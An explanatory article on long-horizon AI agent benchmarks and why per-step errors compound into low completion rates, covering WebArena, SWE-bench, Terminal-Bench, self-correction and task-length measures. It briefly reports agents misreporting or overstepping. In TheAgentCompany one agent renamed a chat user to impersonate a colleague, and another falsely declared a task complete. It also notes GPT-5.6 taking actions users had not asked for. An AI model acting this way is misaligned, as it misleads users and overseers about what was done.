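# Long-horizon agent benchmarks: why AI systems that answer well often fail to finish long tasks

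## What an agent benchmark tests that a question-answering test does not

A long-horizon agent benchmark is a test in which an AI system gets a goal, a set of tools and a working environment, such as a website or a command line, and has to finish a whole job there. The job may take dozens or thousands of actions. The first widely used benchmarks of this type for language models date from 2023. Before that, researchers mostly used question-answering tests, where the model writes one response to one question and a program or a person compares it with an answer key.

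Models that answer questions well often do much worse on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), uses its title to name this shortfall. A model may handle any single step well, yet the agent built on it can't reliably complete a long series of them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is an early example of a system that did well on exam questions but failed most tasks that required it to find information first. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, while people without specialist training score 34.5%. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy for people but require looking things up, opening files and combining the results. One of the simplest is to find how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the GAIA questions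 correctly, while GPT-4, with plugins that let it use tools, answered 15% correctly.

### One question and one task

Each MMLU item is a multiple-choice question. The model picks an option, and a program compares it with the correct answer. Nothing changes while the model answers, and each question is independent of the others.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by comparison, presents a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. In one task, the agent must plan a route through Pittsburgh's art museums and add it to the README, the introductory text file, of a code repository. It has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, choose a sensible order and edit the right file in the right repository. A program then opens the repository and checks the file's contents, a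 check the agent doesn't see while it works.

A language model can't click on anything, since all it does is produce text. The clicking comes from a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Software around the model assembles a text with the instruction, the permitted actions, the last action and the current web page. In WebArena, the page appears as a list of buttons, links and text fields, each with an ID number.
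2. The model writes an action, for example a click on element 1582, which might be the "Add to Cart" button.
3. The software carries out the click in a real browser, and the website responds.
4. The software reads the new page and returns to the first step of the loop.

The loop ends when the model issues a command to stop or when a limit runs out.

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop like this one, and the *harness* is the software that supplies its tools, manages its memory and keeps the loop going. A *step* is one action plus the environment's response. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including every action, observation and message. The *grader* is the program, rubric or judge that decides whether the agent did the task, and the *budget* is the limit on time, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps or money. The *completion rate* is the share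 of runs that meet the benchmark's full standard for a finished task. Usage varies somewhat between papers. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use "agent" to mean only the model and its prompts, without the harness.

### What changes when the model has to act

A mistake on a question-answering test affects only one question, but an agent's mistake can affect every later step, because each step starts from the results of the ones before it. In one scenario from *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent builds a Gomoku game (five in a row) over five successive tasks. Each task adds features to the code from the previous one, so a bad decision in the first is still there in the fifth. The benchmark's scenarios take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average, which leaves a lot of room for small errors to compound. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats question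 answering as the minimal case of agent work, in which the system reads its workspace but leaves it unchanged.

Some of an agent's changes are also permanent. A user can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent cannot take back a sent message and may not be able to recover an overwritten file. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on a test in which evaluators place a user's own edits in the working environment and measure whether the model can complete its task without overwriting them. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take or attempt actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates were low. Most benchmarks make such mistakes less serious than they would be in real use. WebArena, for example, includes scripts that return every site to the same starting state, so a destructive mistake spoils one run but causes no lasting loss of data.

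An agent benchmark also tests whether a system notices its own mistakes. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, but many mistakes do not. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm in which a language model plays the agent's colleagues. In one run, the agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on the company chat, so it renamed another user to that person's name and carried on. The chat program allows users to be renamed, so it did not flag the mistake. Software repairs can also fail unnoticed, when a change fixes the reported bug but breaks something else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, therefore runs a median of 51 additional tests per task to check that functions that already worked still do.

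An agent also has to decide when it is done, and it can stop too early or too late. In another run at the simulated firm, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as complete, which is a *false finish*. In WebArena, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Much of this came from a line in the prompt that told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. Without that line, its completion rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but it recognized fewer of the tasks that really were impossible (44% instead of 78%). Other agents don't stop at all. In *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), agents hit the turn limit or got stuck repeating themselves in 67.9% of runs on questions about a large database of linked facts.

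The last difference is scoring. A student who answers 90 of 100 questions correctly gets 90%, but an agent that meets nine of ten requirements has usually failed the task. SWE-bench, for example, counts an issue as resolved only if every relevant test passes. In TheAgentCompany, the best agent fully completed 30.3% of the tasks but earned about 48% of the available points on an average task. The 48% is calculated from the benchmark's partial-credit score of 39.3%, which gives equal weight to the share of points earned and to full completion. People also fail tasks by getting only part of them right. Half of the human failures in WebArena came from misread instructions, incomplete answers or incomplete actions, such as giving a customer's name without the email address.

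In a question-answering test, the response is the work, so a reader who knows the subject can judge it. In an agent task, the final response only describes the work, and however fluent it is, it isn't evidence that the work was done. An agent can write "I have added the route to the README" whether or not it changed the file, and it may have changed other things it doesn't mention, so the grader has to look at the repository.

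GAIA falls between the two kinds of test. Its grader only compares a short answer with a key, as in an exam, but Mialon and colleagues chose answers that are unlikely to appear in plain text in a model's training data. So a correct answer is indirect evidence that the system completed the steps. It gives little evidence about side effects, though, because the questions don't require the system to upload, post or book anything.

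### The first benchmarks and their scores

WebArena appeared in July 2023 with 812 tasks. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of them. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, taking an average of 110 seconds per task.

AgentBench followed in August and covered eight environments, including a Linux command line, a card game and a simulated household. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models, and GPT-4 came first in six of the eight environments. It succeeded on 78% of the household tasks but only 42.4% of the command-line ones. Its overall score was 4.01, about four times the average of all tested models, which the scale sets to 1.

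SWE-bench came out in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of them. This wasn't an agent result in the present sense, because Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files picked by a search program, and the model had to write the whole repair in one go, without running the code or opening another file. At one common setting, the search program found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the cases. When Claude 2 was given the right files, with nothing else changed, it resolved 4.8%, which is still very low but about two and a half times the first score.

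GAIA followed in November 2023. GPT-4 with tools scored at most 30% on its easiest level and zero on the hardest, where questions need more steps and more tools. People took about 6 minutes to answer the simplest questions and 17 to answer the most complex. These times, together with WebArena's 110 seconds, suggest that the original gap had little to do with work that people would consider long.

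TheAgentCompany, first published in December 2024, moved closer to office work, with 175 tasks in software, project management, finance, administration and human resources. For an updated version of the paper, Xu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged about 27 steps and $4 per task. They lacked the resources to measure how people would do, but they found that agents were better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks, many of which most people would find easier.

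Scores have risen a great deal since. The best result on GAIA's 165 public questions in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, by Claude Opus 4. SWE-bench's successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks. In September 2026, the software vendor Morph listed a score of 65.7% on it for the model Hy4 preview, a figure from the score aggregator llm-stats. Morph noted that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models at the time, had no entries yet.

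### Terminal-Bench

The rise is easiest to follow on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Its developers chose the terminal because it is text-based, which suits language models, and because it can do so much. According to Snorkel AI, which hosts a leaderboard for the benchmark, the first version had 80 tasks in May 2025 and version 2.0 had 89 in November. The tasks include compiling programs, training models and configuring servers.

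Each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The standard harness, Terminus 2, is very simple. The model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between steps (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026).

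By autumn 2026, leading models scored near 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from an independent testing firm, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the same Claude model at 85.02%, so the tester and settings can change a score by about six points. The harness also affects scores. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

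Defects in the tasks caused some of the earlier failures. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. In some, the instructions did not match the tests, and in others the budget was too tight for a valid solution to finish. After the repairs, every task had been solved by at least one agent.

A score near 90% doesn't mean that agents can do terminal work in general. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's developers collected 74 harder and often longer tasks, and the best model completed 34.4% of them. Claude Fable 5 dropped from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8%. For version 4.0, the developers removed eight tasks, leaving 66. They removed two of the eight because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. They also fixed 19 other tasks and adjusted the time and computing allowances, so scores on different versions can't be compared directly.

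OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The same model scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about eight points lower. These scores alone can't show whether the gap comes from having to act, because the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

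## How small error rates per step become low completion rates

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most of its long tasks. If a task has a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it, the agent needs a hundred correct steps in a row.

### The basic model

Suppose that an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, its *per-step accuracy*. Suppose also that p stays the same throughout the task, that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that the agent never repairs an error. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, the agent finishes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. (The same multiplication applies to a task with many separate requirements, if the agent has to meet all of them.)

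To find the length of task that the agent can finish with some probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For 99% accuracy and a 50% chance of success, n is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Per-step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
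| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When accuracy is high, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a model with a tenth of the errors can do tasks ten times as long. This difference is hard to see on tests of short questions. On a 100-question test, a model with 99.9% accuracy gets a perfect score 90% of the time, and a model with 99% accuracy gets one 37% of the time. Their expected scores differ by less than one question, so a single test often won't separate them.

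*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the pace of progress. By its formula, a model must improve from 50% to 71% per-step accuracy to double its 50% length from one step to two. To double it from 32 steps to 64, the model needs only to go from 97.9% to 98.9%. So progress that looks slow on question-answering tests can be fast when measured in task length.

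### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that today's language models can't be made reliable. These models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun restates the argument in his lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. He calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still presenting this conclusion in September 2025.

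The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. Under these assumptions, an error rate of 0.1% per token would make half of all outputs go wrong within about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text. An agent would need to make fewer than one error per million tokens to finish even half of AgencyBench's million-token scenarios without repair.

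The usual reply is that models do recover from mistakes. A commenter on the online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up with the right one, so the probability of error doesn't have to grow with every token.

I think this reply refutes the formula but doesn't answer a second argument, made by another participant in the same discussion. A model learns from text that people wrote, and each token it generates takes it a little further from that text. Once a model has wrongly written that a queen is off the chessboard, it continues as if that were true, and its next moves get worse. In a game that one participant tried, GPT-4 played legal chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

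So there are two things to measure: how often agents repair their errors, and whether an error makes further errors more likely.

### How much repair helps

If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps, and fixes a share r of those errors before they do lasting damage, its fatal error rate is e(1−r) per step. Its chance of finishing n steps is then (1−e(1−r))ⁿ. An agent with a 1% error rate that fixes 90% of its errors has a fatal error rate of 0.1%, which gives it a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and repairs nothing has the same chance.

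If an agent fixes a fraction r of its errors, the length of task it can finish at a given success rate grows by a factor of about 1/(1−r). Fixing half its errors doubles that length, and fixing 90% of them multiplies it by ten. Most of the gain therefore comes from fixing the errors that are hardest to fix.

Measured repair rates are closer to 50% than to 90%. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 trajectories from agents that worked in browsers and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked them. Agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the share ranged from 46% to 66% depending on the model. By the formula, repair at these rates multiplies reach by about two or three if every unrepaired error is fatal, though some will not be.

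Correcting a mistake also uses up steps. In one of these runs, the agent was searching for a flight and clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there, noticed the mistake one step later, and then needed three more steps to reopen the airline's site and resume the search.

An agent with a lower error rate doesn't necessarily have a higher repair rate. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the Error Depth Hypothesis, a proposal that stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for them to correct on their own. If a new model halves its error rate from 1% to 0.5% but its repair rate drops from 90% to 80%, the rate of fatal errors stays at 0.1% and the model gets no further than before.

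Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are separate. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a Python program over a chain of tasks, with one chance to fix the code whenever a test failed. How far a model got was only partly correlated with how often it repaired its failures, and some smaller models were good at repair but didn't get very far. GPT-5 did best on both measures. These results don't refute the hypothesis, because it is about correction without outside feedback, and here the models learned from failed tests that something was wrong. Chen and colleagues report that, without such feedback, asking a model to correct its reasoning doesn't reliably help and can make its answers worse.

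The repair rate depends on the environment as well as the model. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) cut the connection just after a server had carried out an action, before the agent received the confirmation. The agent then couldn't tell whether, say, a customer's payment had gone through. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks without this fault. With it, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Trying again duplicated the action in 53% of trials, so the attempted repair added an error. With the same models, the recovery rate for one task, renewing a subscription, rose from 40% to 100% when each request carried an identifier that let the server ignore duplicates.

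### Voting on every step

A system can also catch errors before it acts on them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, so 99.9% accuracy per move leaves practically no chance of a perfect run.

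For each move, their system sampled answers from GPT-4.1 mini until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the error rate per step falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The system made all of its million-odd moves correctly.

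This shows that a model with a fairly ordinary error rate can be part of a very reliable system, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the task into moves. Each call to the model contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so the model never had to handle a long history. Voting also works only if errors differ from sample to sample, because it can't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. One move took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. The system also discarded very long or badly formatted responses, because these tended to produce repeated errors on the same move.

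### Testing execution alone

Ordinary tasks make it hard to test whether per-step accuracy stays constant, because the later steps may be more difficult than the early ones. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that repeats the same operation at every step. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The model doesn't need to plan or to know anything outside the prompt, so the task tests only what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out a given plan.

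The first test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with the same accuracy on every turn would fall below 50% by that point if it got less than about 95.5% of turns right. The larger models lasted many more turns than the smaller ones, even where their first-turn scores were almost the same.

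The models were almost perfectly accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell when they also had to keep a running total across turns.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This way, one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as a failure. These scores also fell as the runs went on, so per-turn accuracy wasn't constant.

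### Self-conditioning

One possible reason for the decline is that the text in front of the model keeps getting longer, and another is that it increasingly contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that had a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as more errors were inserted into the history, an effect called *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong answers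 is likely to continue with more of them.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, though. That figure counts only runs with no mistakes, so their histories contain no errors that could affect the model. When one error is fatal, later errors don't change the completion rate. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where the agent could still recover from an error, because the agent has to do the remaining work at a lower accuracy.

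Errors also come in clusters, which makes average accuracy a poor guide to completion. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, for an average accuracy of 99%. If each run contains one error, no run is error-free, but if all the errors are in one run, the other 99 are error-free. The basic model's figure of 37% error-free runs is for errors that fall at random.

Reasoning before answering largely removed the effect. With "thinking" mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text. The setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn more or less afresh.

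Other remedies worked less well:

- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this is possible only when the older turns contain nothing the model still needs.
- Telling the model to check its previous total helped Gemma 3 at first. The checks then filled up its context, and accuracy collapsed sooner.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers brought only a small improvement.

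In a separate test, the models received a list of words all at once and had to return the total in a single response. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get beyond six words.

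If accuracy is constant across steps, those lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.99% for GPT-5, 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models would score almost the same on a short test, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. All three are 2025 models, well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning contributes to failures in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its own mistake or just have no better idea.

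### Results from 2026

Some of the apparent decline in accuracy over a long task comes from later steps being harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step record-keeping task, without reasoning, and scored the parts of each step separately. The model made no errors in counting the records across 8,000 steps. Its error rate in judging whether it had already seen a record rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, but it got no worse at recognizing a record from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors involved repeats of records from at least 150 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and new records that the model mistook for old ones.

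Serval also notes that the share of error-free runs falls as runs get longer even if the error rate is constant, so the fall doesn't show that the error rate is rising. To find out whether it is rising, a researcher has to look at the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far.

In another part of the experiment, Serval replaced the model's count with one that was ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the same model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

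Given these findings, it may make sense for a harness to delete errors from an agent's history in a running-sum task, because the total exists only there. In other tasks, an agent's mistakes can also change files and databases, and those changes remain after the harness edits the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had both models continue 319 half-finished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly schedule.

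The models got 66% of the next few entries right when given a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers left the wrong value in the plan but rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the right one all along. The share of correct entries was then 44%, compared with 50% with the original history. The scored entries usually included the wrong one, and a model that relied on the false record had no indication that it needed fixing. The models had only 24 steps to continue, and most runs used all of them, so this limit may explain part of the difference.

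Models also often fail at long tasks that involve no tools or files. *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that can take up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can handle each step individually. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. A model that got each step right 97.7% of the time and never corrected its errors would solve about 9.8% of 100-step problems, so GPT 5.2's score is compatible with simple compounding. It doesn't prove that compounding is the cause, because the model also has to work out which steps to take and may fail at that instead.

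Newer models still do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes with several stages. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Scenes with more stages may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the decline.

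## Stating how long a task is, and testing whether length itself lowers success

Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, but longer tasks also tend to be harder and to have more requirements. To test whether length itself lowers success, a researcher needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on how well the agent did, and then has to change the length while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult.

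### Measures of length

The measure that works across the widest range of tasks is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a research organization that evaluates AI systems, explains how to obtain it for software tasks. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.)

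A task's measured length depends on who does it. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks its figures are probably too high for an expert. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who works on the same code every day might need much less time. Counting only successful attempts can make the figure too low, because a person who gives up after six hours isn't counted. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

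The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, as GPT-4's failures on WebArena's short tasks showed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write in one go a program that a person would write and test in stages.

A second measure of a task's length, defined in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is the smallest number of actions that a perfect agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions, from the first search to the checkout, even if a real agent takes more. The number can come from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task or a formal description of the task.

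A step count leaves out the work of figuring out which steps to take. A one-line bug fix may take three actions for a programmer who knows where the bug is, but a day of searching for one who doesn't. The count also depends on the tools. A single typed command can rename a hundred files, while an agent that works with a mouse may need hundreds of clicks. Step counts are therefore not a useful way to compare the length of a website task with that of a robot-arm task.

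The other common measures are the steps, tokens and wall-clock time an agent used. The harness can log these automatically, but they describe a run and not the task. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems the same 11 professional projects, such as financial due diligence and drug-safety reporting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly the same final scores, 65.0 and 63.7 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 worked for an average of 10.5 hours per project and used 124 million tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed 2.05 hours and 36 million tokens. Measured by wall-clock time, the same projects were about five times as long for Claude Opus 5.

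The same model can use several times as many tokens in one harness as in another. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) ran GPT-5.6-luna on 300 SWE-bench tasks in several harnesses. In ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting, the model used a median of 128,000 tokens per task and completed 60.3% of them. In a harness that separates planning from execution, it used 1.075 million tokens and completed 22.3%.

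Wall-clock time also depends on how fast the provider runs the model and how long the agent waits for something to happen. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in which the agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions but changed only two things outside the agent. They conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They call a task long if its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, handling dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

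### Required and realized length

A task's *required length* is the amount of work it needs, and a run's *realized length* is the amount of work the agent actually does. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can lead an agent to take 80 operations on a task that needs 20. The realized length is then 80, but the required length is still 20.

For example, in a trace from Wang, Bai and colleagues, an agent in an online shop had to report the total of the latest cancelled order. It opened the order page, left for the video games section without reading the total, and later did the same thing. At step 32 it read the correct total, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games section before reporting it. The run reached the 60-step limit without an answer.

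If runs like this are common, most of the longest runs on a benchmark will be failures, even if length itself doesn't lower success. Wang, Peng and Wang found such a pattern when they tested the Adaptive Consistency Graph, a memory system that stores an agent's observations and selects the relevant parts before each step. One test used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, the agent succeeded in 88.7% of runs that took 1 to 20 actions and in 6.9% of runs that took 61 to 100.

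These figures don't prove that agents break down over long runs, as a simple example shows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that each require ten steps. An agent knows how to do 80 of them and finishes each in ten steps. It can't do the other 20, so it keeps trying until it reaches a limit of 100 steps. Its success rate is then 100% in short runs and 0% in long ones, although every task requires the same number of steps.

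The same thing probably happened to some extent on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent can stop as soon as it finds an answer and otherwise keeps searching. In the plain ReAct loop, the same model succeeded in 279 of 287 runs of 1 to 20 actions (97.2%) and in 24 of 170 runs of 61 to 100 (14.1%). Those 170 runs were a fifth of the total but contained more than half of the failures. The questions also differ in difficulty, and a hard one can cause both a long search and a wrong answer. Wang, Pneg and Wang note that observed length reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's behavior.

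Comparing two agents on runs of the same length has a similar problem, because each agent's behavior determines which tasks fall into each length group. An agent that gives up early on difficult questions has fewer failures among its long runs and more among its short ones. One harness in the study had high success rates in several of the shorter groups on BrowseComp-Plus but completed only 48.4% of all questions, compared with 68.2% for ReAct.

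It is better to group tasks by something fixed before the agent starts. For the SWE-bench tasks, Wang, Peng and Wang counted the separate blocks of code that the reference solution changes. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, ReAct completed 65.3% of the tasks with one block and 37.8% of those with three. When tasks from the same benchmark were grouped by the number of actions taken, ReAct's success rate fell from 84.8% to 34.7%. The groups aren't directly comparable, but counting blocks rules out the possibility that failure made a task look long. Repairs in three places may still be harder for reasons other than length.

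A flat curve can also mislead. In another harness, GPT-5.6-luna completed between 12% and 14% of the tasks whether the solution changed one block, two or three. Its success rate barely varied because it failed most of the tasks in every group.

### Why 1,000 short tasks don't make a long one

Required length also depends on what counts as one task. If an agent has to solve 1,000 separate mathematics problems that each take a person an hour, METR regards this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could take one problem each and finish within the hour. The same applies to finding a few facts in ten million words of text, which people could divide among themselves. METR calls a task long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has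 already been tried.

A score on the 1,000 problems could still look like a score on a very long task. If all of them must be correct to pass, an agent that solves each problem 99% of the time passes about 0.004% of the time, even though a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the others.

Success can fall as a task grows for several reasons. The agent may work less well late in a long run, for instance because its context has filled up. An early mistake may spoil later parts that depend on it. Or the longer task may have more requirements, any of which the agent can miss.

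Researchers can check the last possibility by multiplying the agent's success rates on the separate parts. If the completion rate for the whole task is close to that product, the number of requirements is enough to explain the rate. If the completion rate is much lower, something else must also have gone wrong, such as an error that spread from one part to the next.

### HORIZON: making short tasks longer

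Wang, Bai and colleagues created a benchmark, HORIZON, by lengthening short tasks in one of two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent can't skip. A command-line task typically gets one or two more permission checks at each level, and a database task may get two or three more filters. Breadth extension joins several short tasks into one. In one combined web task, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush and then report the totals of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order.

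The tasks cover four domains: websites, a Linux command line, database queries and a simulation of two robot arms that move colored cubes. The web tasks come from WebArena and the command-line tasks from AgentBench. In these two domains, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini completed without a failure in a baseline run. This makes it unlikely that the model failed the longer versions only because it lacked some basic skill. (It doesn't exclude luck. A model that can do a task 80% of the time would pass a single trial four times in five, so some of the selected tasks might have failed on a second attempt at their original length.)

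They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet and collected 3,132 trajectories, 93% of them from the web and command-line domains. Success generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for command-line and database tasks. The robot tasks became much harder as soon as they got longer:

| Length of the robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
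|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

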